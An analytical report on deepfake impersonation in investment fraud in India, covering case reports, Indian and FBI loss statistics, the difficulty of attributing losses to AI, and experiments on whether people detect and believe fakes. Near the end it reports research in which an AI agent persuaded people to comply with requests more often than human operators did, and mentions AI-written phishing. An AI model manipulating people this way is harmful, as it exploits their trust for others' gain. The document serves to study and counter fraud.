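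Reports of the Modi and Hyderabad cases are just as vague about the method. The Tamil newspaper Daily Thanthi (2026) tagged its story on the Modi case with "deepfake video" and the names of Sitharaman, Ambani's son Anand and Sudha Murty, an author and philanthropist married to Narayana Murthy. The businessman may have seen several fakes, or one that featured all of them. The Telugu newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026) reported that the Hyderabad doctor believed an advertisement in Sitharaman's name, which could have been a deepfake, an old photograph or a few lines of text.

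Kerala police announced the 45-year-old woman's loss on 12 November 2026, the Hindi newspaper Punjab Kesari (2026) reported. The Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) covered her case alongside that of a farmer who lost ₹49.1 lakh, and in its headline attributed both losses, nearly ₹1 crore in all, to a video. But the farmer apparently fell for an unrelated import scam, so the headline figure is roughly double the loss that the Sitharaman video could have caused. Three Kerala losses that month did follow a Sitharaman video, but the video was reported to be AI-generated only in the smallest case, the Vadakara couple's loss of ₹3 lakh.

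### Which faces appear in the losses

Sitharaman appears in seven of the 13 cases, business leaders in four, and Modi and Sadhguru in one each. None of the cases involved Chauhan, Ramamurthy or the Reserve Bank governor. The 13 victims lost about ₹9.7 crore ($1 million) in total, using the forum post's figures for the two Bengaluru residents. The Sadhguru case accounts for almost two-fifths of that, and one more case of its size would change the ranking by losses, so the number of cases is a safer guide than the amounts lost.

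None of the 13 victims had responded to a fake market official. Although they are not a random sample, this makes it unlikely that fake market officials account for a large part of the losses that victims report. If one victim in five had responded to a fake official, a random sample of 13 would include no such victims only about 5 percent of the time. If the share were one in 20, the sample would include none about half the time.

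Fame is the simplest explanation. Nearly every Indian adult would recognise Sitharaman, the finance minister, but far fewer would recognise the head of BSE. Fraudsters who pay for advertisements have good reason to choose the face that attracts more people, so there may also be many more fakes of Sitharaman. Nobody has published how many people saw each fake, so the seven cases can't show that hers persuade a larger share of viewers.

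Police may also never hear from some victims of the exchange fakes. Ramamurthy told the BBC he worried that people would "get cheated into buying or selling stocks". Someone who buys a real share through a real broker because of a fake tip, and then sees the price fall, has no obvious culprit to report and might never learn that the video was fake. A person who has sent money to a trading app that won't pay out knows that something is wrong and has bank transfers to show the police.

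The record also depends on which cases get reported. At least 11 of the 13 cases come from three southern states, Karnataka, Kerala and Telangana, including five from Bengaluru. Fraudsters have no obvious reason to avoid Delhi or Kolkata, so the pattern probably depends largely on which police forces brief reporters and which newspapers print the details. Losses that involve a famous face are also more newsworthy. A retired person who loses ₹20 lakh through a plain link may get no coverage, while the same loss after a fake video of the finance minister makes headlines, so fakes look more common among victims than they are.

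## How much of the money lost to investment fraud can be attributed to AI impersonation?

India has no figure for the share of investment fraud losses caused by AI impersonation, because its national cyber fraud statistics record the amount reported lost and the type of fraud but not whether the fraudsters used AI. The nearest thing to a measurement comes from the United States, where complaints that mention AI accounted for about 7 percent of the money reported lost to investment fraud in 2025. A mention of AI does not reliably show that a deepfake caused the loss, but the US figure is still a better starting point than the much larger projection that a deepfake-detection company published for India.

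### What Indians report losing

Indians reported losing ₹22,845 crore to cyber fraud in 2024 and ₹22,495 crore (about $2.4 billion) in 2025, according to Home Ministry data in ThePrint's *Cybercrime saw 24% spike in 2025* (2026). Investment fraud, which includes Ponzi schemes and cryptocurrency scams as well as fake share trading, accounted for 76 percent of the 2025 losses, or about ₹17,100 crore, but only 35 percent of the cases. If both percentages apply to the 28.15 lakh cases ThePrint gives for the year, the average loss was about ₹1.7 lakh in investment cases and about ₹30,000 in all others.

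IANS (2026) reported a lower total for 2025, ₹19,813 crore, on 3 January, based on an I4C compilation of 2,177,524 complaints. By mid-February the count on the national reporting portal had grown to more than 24 lakh complaints and ₹22,495 crore, according to Free Press Journal's *Over 24 Lakh Cyber Complaints, ₹22,495 Crore Fraud Reported In 2025* (2026). The January total is probably lower because it was published only three days after the year ended.

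Later government totals fit the larger figure for 2025, ₹22,495 crore. The New Indian Express' *Over 80 per cent of India's cyber fraud losses since 2020* (2026) gives ₹45,344 crore for 2024 and 2025 together, which is the sum of that figure and the January compilation's ₹22,849 crore for 2024. Losses fell by 13 percent in 2025 if the January figure for that year is used, but barely changed if the later one is.

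The same caution applies to 2026. Outlook Money reported 1.27 million complaints and losses of more than ₹10,178 crore between 1 January and 30 June. Those losses were about 10 percent below half of the 2025 total. A police officer in Maharashtra, the state with the largest losses, put this year's decline there at 10 to 15 percent (Kuchik, 2026, *Maharashtra Cyber Receives Up To 10,000 Complaints Daily*). But the reported total for 2025 grew by 13.5 percent between January and February, and a similar revision to the half-year figure would wipe out the national decline. Investment fraud remains the largest part of the problem where police have published a breakdown. *Online Frauds Drain Rs 205 Crore In Cyberabad* (Laxminarayana, 2026) reported in December that online trading schemes took nearly ₹129 crore of the ₹205 crore that victims lost in Cyberabad, the police district that covers Hyderabad's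 western suburbs.

None of these figures separates out losses involving AI. I4C divides the 2025 losses into six categories: investment schemes, "digital arrest" (in which callers pose as police), credit card fraud, sextortion, e-commerce fraud, and fraud through apps or malware. Their shares add up to 100 percent, leaving no separate category for AI cases. I4C does track where frauds come from, and traced 45 percent of the 2025 complaints to Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos.

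The National Crime Records Bureau, which compiles the cases that police register, has no AI category either. The Pioneer's *Telangana ranked first in cyber fraud* (2026) reports that the bureau began counting "marketing or investment fraud" separately only in 2024, when it recorded 3,044 cases, and that it keeps no data on the money lost. These counts depend heavily on how willing each state's police are to register a case. Telangana had 64 percent of the country's registered cyber fraud cases in 2024, but only about 4 percent of the complaints to the national portal in 2025.

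Even with a new category, the bureau's figures would cover only a small fraction of the fraud. According to ThePrint's figures, police received 28.15 lakh cybercrime complaints in 2025 and opened formal investigations into about 2 percent of them (55,484). In the other 98 percent, probably no one with the right tools examined any video involved.

It would be more useful for complaint forms to ask whether the victim had seen a video of a famous person, and for police to keep a copy of it. Some forces already record similar details, such as which app the fraudster used. *Panel turns heat on big tech* (Singh, 2026) reports that Hyderabad's city police linked 2,367 cybercrime cases between 2024 and mid-2026 to Meta's platforms, almost 90 percent of them to WhatsApp, and found that nearly two-thirds involved fake investment schemes.

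### What the FBI counted

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the public. It labelled complaints as "AI Related" for the first time for 2025, so there is no earlier year to compare. The shares in the table are calculated from figures in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*. Business email compromise is the FBI's term for tricking a company into sending money, often by posing as its boss, and is the closest American category to India's Boss Scam.

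| Complaints to the FBI, 2025 | All | AI-related | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud: complaints | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Investment fraud: losses | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise: complaints | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% |
| Business email compromise: losses | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| All crime types: complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% |
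| All crime types: losses | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

A complaint is labelled AI-related if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", so the AI-related share depends on what victims noticed and chose to write down.

This count misses every victim who never realised that a video or voice was synthetic. The better the fake, the less likely the victim is to mention it, so the count could fall while the use of deepfakes rose. The FBI argues that the gap between $632 million and more than $8 billion demonstrates that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved, but the gap would look the same if most of the frauds had used no AI at all.

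Another FBI programme provides better support for the bureau's suspicion. PPC Land reported that in 2025 FBI agents contacted 3,780 people who were being defrauded in cryptocurrency investment schemes, and that 78 percent of them did not know it. People who do not realise they are being defrauded are unlikely to have noticed a synthetic voice used in the fraud.

The label also includes complaints that don't involve impersonation. The FBI describes fraudsters who use AI to hold thousands of slightly different text conversations at once, which doesn't require copying anyone's likeness. Many fake platforms also advertise profits from "AI trading". A victim who repeats that claim in the complaint has mentioned AI, even if the platform only displayed made-up numbers. Other victims may have guessed that their caller was a deepfake after reading about deepfakes in the news.

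In the table, victims of investment fraud mention AI nearly three times as often as complainants in general, and 11 times as often as companies tricked into sending money. Fake celebrity endorsements could explain the difference. Sales pitches that advertise AI could also explain it, since a scammer who impersonates a chief executive to get an urgent transfer has no need to mention AI. The published tables break down AI-related complaints by type of crime, not by what the AI did, so they don't show which explanation is right.

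Another FBI category, "investment club" scams, resembles the Indian schemes. Fraudsters draw people into chat groups that promote particular shares, and the FBI mentions AI-generated videos of celebrities and chief executives as part of these scams. It received about 1,600 such complaints in 2025, with losses of $160 million. Even if all of these victims had mentioned AI, their losses would account for only a quarter of the $632 million.

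The victims who mentioned AI lost about $145,000 each on average, compared with $117,000 for other investment victims. This difference of about a quarter may reflect how people report fraud rather than how persuasive deepfakes are. Someone who has lost more money has more reason to write a long, detailed complaint, including theories about how the fraud worked, and a longer complaint is more likely to mention AI.

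### Applying the American share to India

It is easy to transfer the American share to India:

- 76 percent of ₹22,495 crore is about ₹17,100 crore, India's reported investment fraud losses in 2025.
- 7.3 percent of ₹17,100 crore is about ₹1,250 crore, or roughly $130 million.

The result illustrates scale and should not be quoted as an estimate for India. It assumes that Indian victims encounter AI, notice it and mention it at the same rates as Americans, which nobody has checked. The frauds also differ. Cryptocurrency schemes accounted for about 84 percent of American investment fraud losses, while most of the Indian victims in the previous sections sent money by bank transfer after seeing what appeared to be a minister or a business leader. Indian complainants also write in many languages, and the complaint system has never included a question about AI.

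Even if the share did carry over, ₹1,250 crore would be the losses of people who mentioned AI. It would include some who encountered only a chatbot or a boast about AI trading, and exclude others who saw a deepfake but didn't mention AI.

One percent of India's investment fraud losses is about ₹171 crore, so an AI share of 2 percent would mean about ₹340 crore and a share of 40 percent about ₹6,800 crore. The official data can't rule out either, and the individual cases don't narrow the range much. The 13 Indian victims described in the previous section lost about ₹9.7 crore over roughly two years, less than 1 percent of the illustrative figure. Applied to the number of complaints, the American share would imply some 59,000 Indian cases in a single year. Newspapers would cover only a handful of these, so the small number of known cases is equally compatible with a large hidden total and a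 much smaller one.

### Four meanings of "driven by AI"

Some of the confusion comes from the term "AI-driven", which can mean that the fraud involved AI, that the victim noticed the AI, that the victim would not have lost the money without it, or that it let the fraudsters reach more people. The share of losses attributed to AI can vary widely between these definitions, even for the same victims.

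Imagine a hypothetical group of 100 victims who each lost the same amount. In this group, 40 saw a deepfake at some stage, and 7 mentioned AI when they complained. Ten would not have paid if they had seen a plain advertisement instead of the deepfake. Fifteen heard from the fraudsters only because AI had made it cheap to run the scheme in their language, although some of them never saw a deepfake. The share of losses "driven by AI" is then 40, 7, 10 or 15 percent, depending on which of these groups is counted.

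To find out how often a deepfake was present, researchers would have to recover and check the advertisements behind a random sample of complaints. Neither I4C nor the FBI publishes data of this kind. The 13 Indian press cases can't be used to estimate the frequency, because a famous face helped to get them into the news.

Apart from loose mentions of AI, the FBI counts cases in which the victim **noticed** its use. This is the only one of the four meanings with a national count in the evidence here, and it is probably the least interesting, because whether a victim notices AI does not affect how much money the fraud took.

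AI impersonation was necessary to a loss if the victim would not have paid without the fake. Complaint data can't show this, because it doesn't record what victims would have done otherwise. Researchers would have to compare people who saw the fake with similar people who saw the same offer without it. The next section covers what such experiments have found.

Attributed shares of losses can also add up to far more than 100 percent, because a loss can have several necessary causes. The Kozhikode man's whole ₹1.41 crore loss may be attributable to the fake video, but all of it may also be attributable to the people who instructed him or to the accounts that received the money. Even if deepfakes caused, say, 10 percent of losses, it would still be unclear how much of that money other measures could have saved.

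AI could increase total losses by making it cheaper to run fraud in more languages and with more faces, and so to reach more targets. If it did so on a large scale, the national totals should show some sign of it. The Indian figures below come from Asianet Newsable for 2022 to 2024 and the later Free Press Journal count for 2025.

| Year | Reported losses (₹ crore) | Complaints (lakh) | Loss per complaint |
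|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2,290 | 6.9 | ₹33,000 |
| 2023 | 7,463 | 13.1 | ₹57,000 |
| 2024 | 22,849 | 19.2 | ₹1.19 lakh |
| 2025 | 22,495 | over 24 | about ₹94,000 |

These are losses to all cyber fraud, since the series does not give investment fraud separately for each year. Their timing suggests that AI was not the main cause of the growth. Losses quadrupled in 2022 and more than tripled in 2023, before the first warnings about fakes of Ratan Tata and the exchange chiefs. Those fakes appeared between December 2023 and April 2024, and losses tripled again in 2024. But losses stopped growing in 2025, while tools for making deepfakes became better and cheaper.

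That is weak evidence against a large effect, because so much else changed. The government launched its system for reporting financial fraud only in 2021, so some of the early growth must reflect people learning that it existed. The share market boomed in 2024, which gave fraudsters more new investors to target. Home Ministry sources told ThePrint that banks and police had become quicker to block stolen money, which would hold down the 2025 total even if fraudsters reached more people.

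In 2025, complaints rose by about a quarter while the average loss fell by about a fifth. Similarly, in the United States, investment fraud complaints rose by about 50 percent from 2024 and the average loss fell by about 13 percent. AI would produce this pattern if it made targeting cheaper, so that scammers reached more victims who had less to lose or were harder to persuade. A greater willingness to report small losses would also produce it, and the totals don't distinguish between the two explanations.

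A better test would be the affiliate marketers' tracking records from before and after the fraudsters began to use AI.

### Counting incidents

Some researchers have tried to measure the trend from news reports instead of complaints. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the number of reported incidents depends on how readily people report them, how widely people use the technology, and how often its use does harm. A rise in any of the three will raise the count.

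Their remedy is to ask a precise question and estimate harm and exposure separately. For this type of fraud, they ask how many US residents lose money each year among those exposed to online investment scams that use deepfake video, images or voices. If H is the number who lose money and E the amount of exposure, the risk per exposure is H divided by E. Comparing two years gives

change in risk = (H₂ ÷ H₁) ÷ (E₂ ÷ E₁).

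A result above one means exposure has become more dangerous, and a result below one means it has become less dangerous, even if the number of victims is still growing.

The harm estimate starts from the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm involving AI. A program built on a language model picked out the entries relevant to the research question and estimated the lowest and highest number of victims in each. It found 13 matching incidents in 2024, involving between 13 and 1,101 victims, and 21 in 2025, involving between 23 and 970,166.

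A range that wide is useless as a measure of harm. The low end less than doubled between the two years, while the high end grew almost 900-fold, probably because one entry may describe a single pensioner and another an entire campaign or a national statistic. In the paper's main example, on chatbots and self-harm, two entries that combined many cases accounted for nearly all of a similar jump.

Investment fraud complaints to the FBI rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, and reported losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. From these totals, the researchers judged that deepfake scams had probably grown too, but with low confidence, because the totals include fraud that didn't involve AI.

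Mengesha and colleagues also tried to allow for victims who never complain. American surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggested that only about 4.8 percent of victims of mass-market fraud report it to a government body or a consumer organisation, so they multiplied the complaints by about 20. This gives around 1.24 million victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025. They describe these people as victims of "deepfake enabled" scams, while conceding that they can't tell how many of the complaints involved a deepfake. The figure is reasonable as a rough guess about cryptocurrency fraud, but it is far too high for deepfakes because it assumes that every scheme of this type used one. Multiplying the 4,356 investment complaints that mentioned AI by the same factor gives about 87,000 victims, one-fourteenth as many.

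Exposure is even harder to measure, because nobody knows how many fraudulent investment offers Americans receive. Fraudsters don't publish their failures, and people who ignore an advertisement don't report it. The available substitutes are security companies' figures, such as a fourfold rise in deepfakes detected worldwide between 2023 and 2024, or a 1,300 percent rise in deepfake fraud attempts at contact centres a year later, but neither figure measures investment advertisements.

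Harm rose by a factor of 1.5, but whether the risk per exposure rose or fell depends on how much exposure grew, and that figure is missing. If exposure grew by 20 percent, the risk per exposure rose by 25 percent. If exposure grew fourfold, the risk fell by more than 60 percent. Mengesha and colleagues therefore rightly call the trend "unclassifiable".

Even if exposure to AI impersonation scams has grown faster than the harm they cause, it doesn't follow that people are learning to recognise them. A fraudster who can produce advertisements for almost nothing will show them to people who were never likely to invest, so the share who pay will drop even if nobody has become better at spotting a fake.

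Incident counts are probably even less reliable for India. Mengesha and colleagues point out that databases built on the news over-represent dramatic events reported in English, and several of the Indian losses described earlier appeared in Tamil, Telugu or Malayalam newspapers. The databases also include entries with no new victim, such as BSE's warnings in the OECD's monitor. Another OECD entry, *Experts Warn of AI-Driven Deepfake and Fraud Epidemic in India* (2026), covers a conference in Mumbai where speakers called for better forensic technology and more intelligence sharing. More conferences on deepfakes would produce more such entries.

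### The ₹70,000 crore projection

Pi-Labs, an Indian company that sells deepfake-detection software, projected that deepfake fraud would cost India ₹70,000 crore in 2025. Its report on "deepfake fraud's toll on India" received press coverage in December 2024. Deccan Chronicle's *Jamtara 2.0 and Deepfake Fraud* put the projection in its headline and also cited the company's figure of a 550 percent rise in deepfake-related cybercrime cases since 2019.

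Others then repeated both numbers. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, cites them as evidence of a "deepfake epidemic" and still presents them as a projection, although 2025 was over. Sundar Balasubramanian, who heads the security company Check Point's business in India and South Asia, converted the ₹70,000 crore to $8.4 billion and followed it with the 206 percent increase in cybercrime losses in 2024. That increase, from ₹7,465 crore to ₹22,845 crore, is the official figure for cyber fraud of every kind, which Inc42's *Indians Lost INR 22,845 Cr To Cyber Fraud In 2024* took from a government reply to Parliament. Readers who see the two numbers together could easily think the government has confirmed the growth of deepfake fraud.

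Indians reported losing ₹22,495 crore to all cyber fraud in 2025. The losses projected for deepfakes alone had been three times that, and four times the reported losses to investment fraud.

Pi-Labs's projection of ₹70,000 crore is possible if enough fraud goes unreported. If Indians reported fraud as rarely as the American surveys suggest, and the average unreported loss were as large as the average reported one, the true total for 2025 would be around ₹4.7 lakh crore. Deepfakes would then need to account for only 15 percent of it to reach the projected figure. But people who lose their savings are probably much more likely to go to the police than people who lose the price of a meal, so multiplying reported losses by 20 exaggerates the total. Nobody has measured how much money goes unreported in India, or how much of it involved a deepfake.

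A simpler way to reach the same number is to assume that India's total cyber fraud losses, which tripled in 2024, tripled again in 2025 to ₹69,900 crore. The match may be a coincidence, since the full 2024 total did not exist when Pi-Labs published its report. But on the reported figures, the projection would require losses from all kinds of cyber fraud to triple again and every rupee lost to involve a deepfake.

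Forecasts made during such rapid growth tend to be wrong, including official ones. I4C, the body that collects the complaints, expected Indians to lose more than ₹1.2 lakh crore in 2025, according to NDTV's *Digital Fraud, Cybercriminals Stole Rs 23,000 Crore From Indians In 2024* (2025). That was more than five times what they reported losing.

The 550 percent rise is even harder to assess without the starting number, since an increase from two cases to 13 would also be 550 percent. The National Crime Records Bureau did not count investment fraud separately until 2024, let alone deepfakes, so there is no official Indian count for 2019.

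## Do people believe the fakes, and do fakes make them more likely to pay?

People mistake many fakes for real recordings, and cloned voices are especially hard to notice. It is much less certain that a fake of a famous person makes people more likely to pay. No published experiment seems to have compared how much people pay when the same investment offer comes with and without the famous face. The closest is a Canadian simulation in which scam posts polished with AI drew 22 percent more money than clumsy ones, but it didn't use any real person's likeness.

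### How well people spot fakes

In detection studies, participants try to tell real recordings from synthetic ones. If half the clips are fake, guessing scores about 50 percent. *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (2023) found that most participants did little better than guessing. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that statistically pooled 56 earlier studies and concluded that human detection is inconsistent and often too poor to rely on.

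Other results vary much more. People did well on the faked political speeches in Groh and colleagues' *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* and the clips in Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues' *What I See is What I Hear* (2026). They did badly in Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim's *Synthetic Realities* (2026), which used footage generated by Google's Veo 3 and two other programs. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), on deepfake video, and *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), on synthetic voices, fall in between.

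| Study | What people judged | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| *A Representative Study* | Images and other media (over 3,000 people) | Below 50% for images, at most 60% for the rest |
| Groh and colleagues | Real and faked political speeches on video | 72–87%, depending on the type of clip |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | Real and deepfake videos (780 judgements) | 79% of real videos, 72% of deepfakes |
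| *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* | Real and synthetic speech (1,768 people) | About 67% (median) |
| Pasternak and colleagues | 30 videos each (31 hearing people, 49 deaf or hard of hearing) | 88% and 76% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 36 clips of film, history and nature | 60% |

How well people detect fakes seems to depend heavily on the clips, so it is too strong to say in general that they do no better than chance. The kind of fake also matters. In one of Groh and colleagues' experiments, viewers recognised 83 percent of the deepfakes that used a voice actor, but only 72 percent of those with a computer-generated voice. Fakes of Sitharaman often put a synthetic voice over genuine footage, so the result for computer-generated voices is more relevant to them.

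People also misjudge how well they can spot fakes. Participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* were as confident about the deepfakes as about the real videos, although they got more of the deepfakes wrong. Listeners in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* identified real voices less accurately than most kinds of fake, so they often mistook real speakers for machines.

### The voice of someone you recognise

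A viewer of a scam advertisement is more likely to wonder whether the voice is the minister's than whether the audio is synthetic. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested both questions in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. They cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs, which sells instant voice cloning from $5 a month.

One group of 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some voices were synthetic. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners answered "same person" about 80 percent of the time. The typical listener gave that answer only 11 percent of the time for two different people with similar voices, so listeners weren't just agreeing with everything.

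A second group of 300 listeners, who knew that some voices were AI-generated, correctly labelled 60.8 percent of the clones and 67.4 percent of the real voices. Longer clips were easier to judge, but the average clip lasted only about five seconds. The listeners had also never heard these speakers, whereas many Indians have heard Sitharaman for years and might notice a wrong intonation.

In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake*, Arisoy, Huq and colleagues (2026) showed 24 viewers 104 silent clips of about 13 seconds each and asked whether the person on screen was a particular celebrity, such as Barack Obama. They did not mention deepfakes beforehand. Despite the paper's title, viewers rejected most of the deepfakes. They accepted 29.6 percent as the real person, compared with 7.7 percent of the clips in which a look-alike stood in for a celebrity.

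The viewers also wore a headset that recorded their brains' electrical activity, while a camera tracked their eyes. Neither measure differed significantly between real clips and deepfakes, although the brain recordings did differ for the look-alikes. Only 20 brain recordings were good enough to use, so the study could easily have missed a small effect. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI speech, but their answers were no more accurate afterwards, so the change alone would probably not help them avoid a fraud.

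Arisoy and colleagues found that familiarity with a face made viewers more likely to accept both real and fake clips as genuine. Viewers accepted 31.9 percent of deepfakes of celebrities they knew, against 20.4 percent for actors they had only just met on screen. For genuine clips, the rates were 90.4 percent and 71.8 percent.

There seems to be no comparable test with clips in Hindi, Telugu or Malayalam. The nearest is *Tell me Habibi, is it Real or Fake?* (2025), in which 19 people judged whether clips that mixed Arabic and English were real. Many Indians similarly mix English with their own language. The participants were right 60 percent of the time, but 19 people are too few to support a general claim. *To Tell or Not to Tell* compares American and Indian consumers, but it is about how disclosing a deepfake affects what they intend to buy.

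Watching on a phone may affect whether people spot a fake as much as language does. Barrington and colleagues used clean, high-quality recordings, but a clip forwarded several times on WhatsApp and watched on a small screen has lost some of the detail that might give a fake away. Compression also makes genuine clips look and sound worse, so viewers could become more suspicious of everything or get used to poor quality.

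### Why laboratory accuracy is a poor guide to fraud

Participants in most detection studies know that some clips are fake, and have nothing to do but look for them. Pasternak and colleagues point out that ordinary viewing comes with no such warning. Constant suspicion would also be a bad habit if fakes are rare. Suppose that one video in every 100 in a feed is a deepfake, and that a viewer performs as well as people did in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, catching 72 percent of the fakes and wrongly flagging 21 percent of the real videos. For every 100 videos,

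- fakes caught = 1 × 0.72 = 0.72
- real videos wrongly flagged = 99 × 0.21 = 20.8

The viewer would raise about 29 false alarms for every fake caught. Most people would soon stop checking, and they would be right to.

Distraction had little effect on how well listeners detected fake voices in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026). They scored 68 percent when they did nothing else and 66 percent when they had a second task. People scrolling online may miss fakes more because they have no reason to be suspicious than because they are distracted.

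Average accuracy is also the wrong measure for predicting fraud, because a fraudster needs only a few people to pay. If a million people saw a fake and 90 percent recognized it as one, 100,000 would still believe it.

People can also notice something wrong and still be persuaded. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, showed 365 Americans a seven-minute educational video about viruses. Some saw a version in which the presenter's face, voice or both were synthetic. When both were synthetic, 54 percent thought the video had been altered, compared with 14 percent for the original. Yet the average credibility rating fell only from 6.18 to 5.64 on a seven-point scale.

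This experiment dates from 2023 and used a presenter the viewers did not know. The script was ordinary science teaching, which viewers had good reason to believe whoever read it out. The experiment therefore shows that a credible message can remain believable when the video looks odd, but not that people will believe a lie they would otherwise reject.

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments in which a total of 673 people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral wrong. Some participants first read a warning that the video was fake. Most participants still relied on the confession when they answered questions about the person's guilt, even among those who said they believed the warning. The researchers acknowledge that the way they framed the task may explain part of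 this, because participants who watch a confession and are then asked about guilt may assume that the video is supposed to matter.

None of these participants had anything to gain from believing the video. A person who sees the finance minister promise lakhs of rupees a month may want it to be true, and could therefore overlook mismatched lips more easily. Annika Gustafson, the Swedish journalist who lost her savings to a call centre, suspected a hoax at first but found a reason to dismiss her suspicion. Hers is only one case, and researchers would have to offer participants a tempting return in a laboratory to learn how common this is.

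### Does AI make people invest more?

The Behavioural Insights Team's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investor Scams* (2024), written with Ontario's securities regulator, reports the best experiment on whether fakes make people more likely to pay. The researchers gave 2,010 Canadians $10,000 each in simulated cash to invest across six posts on a mock social media feed, three offering legitimate investments and three promoting scams. Participants earned a little more if their choices did well.

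One group of 480 people saw conventional scam posts with deliberate mistakes in grammar and formatting. Another group of 530 saw versions that the researchers had improved with cheap or free AI tools. (The remaining participants tested protective measures.) People put an average of $4,361 into the conventional scams and $5,328 into the AI-enhanced ones, which is $967, or 22 percent, more. Based on the published averages and spreads, the margin of error is about $330 either way, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

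Someone who split the money evenly across the six posts would have put $5,000 into the scams. People who saw the conventional scams put in somewhat less than that, and people who saw the AI versions put in slightly more. The AI polish seems to have removed whatever helped the first group avoid the scams. That may have been little more than bad grammar, which a competent human copywriter could also have fixed.

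The researchers changed several things at once. They used AI to tidy the wording of one scam and to generate a video for another, in which an invented "respected industry expert" recommended a cryptocurrency. The third scam advertised an AI trading algorithm. The comparison covers all three together, so the effect of the video alone is unknown.

The team judged it inappropriate to test deepfakes but suggested that they could pose an even greater risk. It also argued that AI could do more harm in real life, where the potential losses are far greater. It is at least as plausible that AI would do less harm there, because people tend to be more careful with their own savings than with pretend money. Participants also had to invest all $10,000, so they couldn't scroll past the offers, as nearly everyone who sees a scam advertisement does.

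A second set of three experiments tested how small investors react to deepfake financial news, according to an abstract on World Wide, a website that lists research seminars. Investors reacted more strongly to fake audio and video as it became more realistic. This is the most direct evidence that a fake's quality matters when people make financial judgements, but false news about a company is closer to market manipulation than to a deepfake of a minister inviting people to open an account on a fake platform.

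Trust in a speaker can also affect how reliable people find a video's information without affecting whether they think the video is fake. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* used a deepfake of a supposed witness, whom the researchers described to some participants as highly credible. These participants rated the video's information as more reliable, but thought the video just as likely to be a deepfake. If the same holds for endorsements, a respected minister's face could make an offer more persuasive without making the video look more genuine.

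None of these experiments measures what fraud victims lost, and no field experiment appears to either. Parts of a better test already exist. Toronto Metropolitan University's *designing safeguards against deepfake deception in the digital age* describes deepfakes of Barack Obama and the American health official Dr. Oz on a mock social media platform, where each video urged viewers to click a link and make a small payment. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a test of AI persuasion, let participants keep a real bonus of £1, $1 or ₹180 or invest it. A study could combine the two by showing one group a celebrity deepfake that urges them to invest a real bonus, and giving other groups the same pitch as plain text or from an unknown speaker. The difference in payments would show how much the famous face adds.

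### Better fakes, or more of them?

One view is that more realistic fakes deceive more people. The investor experiments support this, as does the finding that listeners easily mistake a cloned voice for the original speaker's. The other view is that crude fakes already worked well enough, and that AI mainly makes it cheaper to produce more fakes in more languages.

Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, compared crude and sophisticated fakes by showing each of 802 Austrians one of four posts about Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. One post was a genuine clip with an accurate caption. The other three falsely claimed that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine. One of these put a misleading caption on the genuine clip, another was a cheapfake that cut in audio from other interviews, and the third was a deepfake in which a human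 impersonator recorded the words and an app changed the lip movements to match.

Viewers rated the deepfake the least credible of the three clips, about one point below the genuine clip on a seven-point scale and significantly below the cheapfake. Both fakes still changed what people believed. When asked on a seven-point scale whether von der Leyen favoured Christian refugees, viewers of the genuine clip averaged 3.47, viewers of the deepfake 4.01 and viewers of the cheapfake 4.25, with higher scores meaning stronger agreement. The difference between the two fakes was not statistically significant, so the cheapfake misled people about as much as the deepfake did.

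Viewers who were more hostile to immigration did not find the fakes more credible, which is weak evidence against the idea that people overlook faults in a message they like. But political opinions may be a poor stand-in for the hope of getting rich.

Other comparisons had similar results. In *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation*, Hameleers (2024) ran experiments with political cheapfakes and deepfakes and found that audio and video did not make false claims more credible to people. Weikmann and colleagues also cite several earlier experiments in which deepfakes of politicians were no more credible than the same disinformation as text.

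These results are weaker evidence about current deepfakes, because Weikmann and colleagues did their fieldwork in spring 2023. They note that high-quality deepfakes in other studies were as credible as authentic video, so better technology may have removed the disadvantage of the deepfake they tested. But their results give little reason to expect better deepfakes to mislead many more people than a skilful cheapfake does.

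Evidence that AI makes deception faster and cheaper is easier to find. The Behavioural Insights Team describes a 2018 program that wrote phishing posts aimed at particular people. It worked much faster than a human, and its posts had a similar click rate in a small experiment. A researcher at Oxford later used OpenAI's models to write a different phishing message for each of more than 600 British members of Parliament, for a fraction of a cent each. Fake video and voice are cheap too. Barrington and colleagues report that a magician earned $150 for cloning President Biden's voice for a call that reached an estimated tens of thousands of American voters in January 2024.

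AI could also take over the long conversations that follow the advertisement, where call centres now spend most of their effort. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) cites an experiment in which an AI agent chatted with people for a week and then got 46 percent of them to comply with a request, compared with 18 percent for human operators. If that result carries over to investment fraud, AI would make these conversations cheaper to run and more persuasive, even without impersonating a celebrity.

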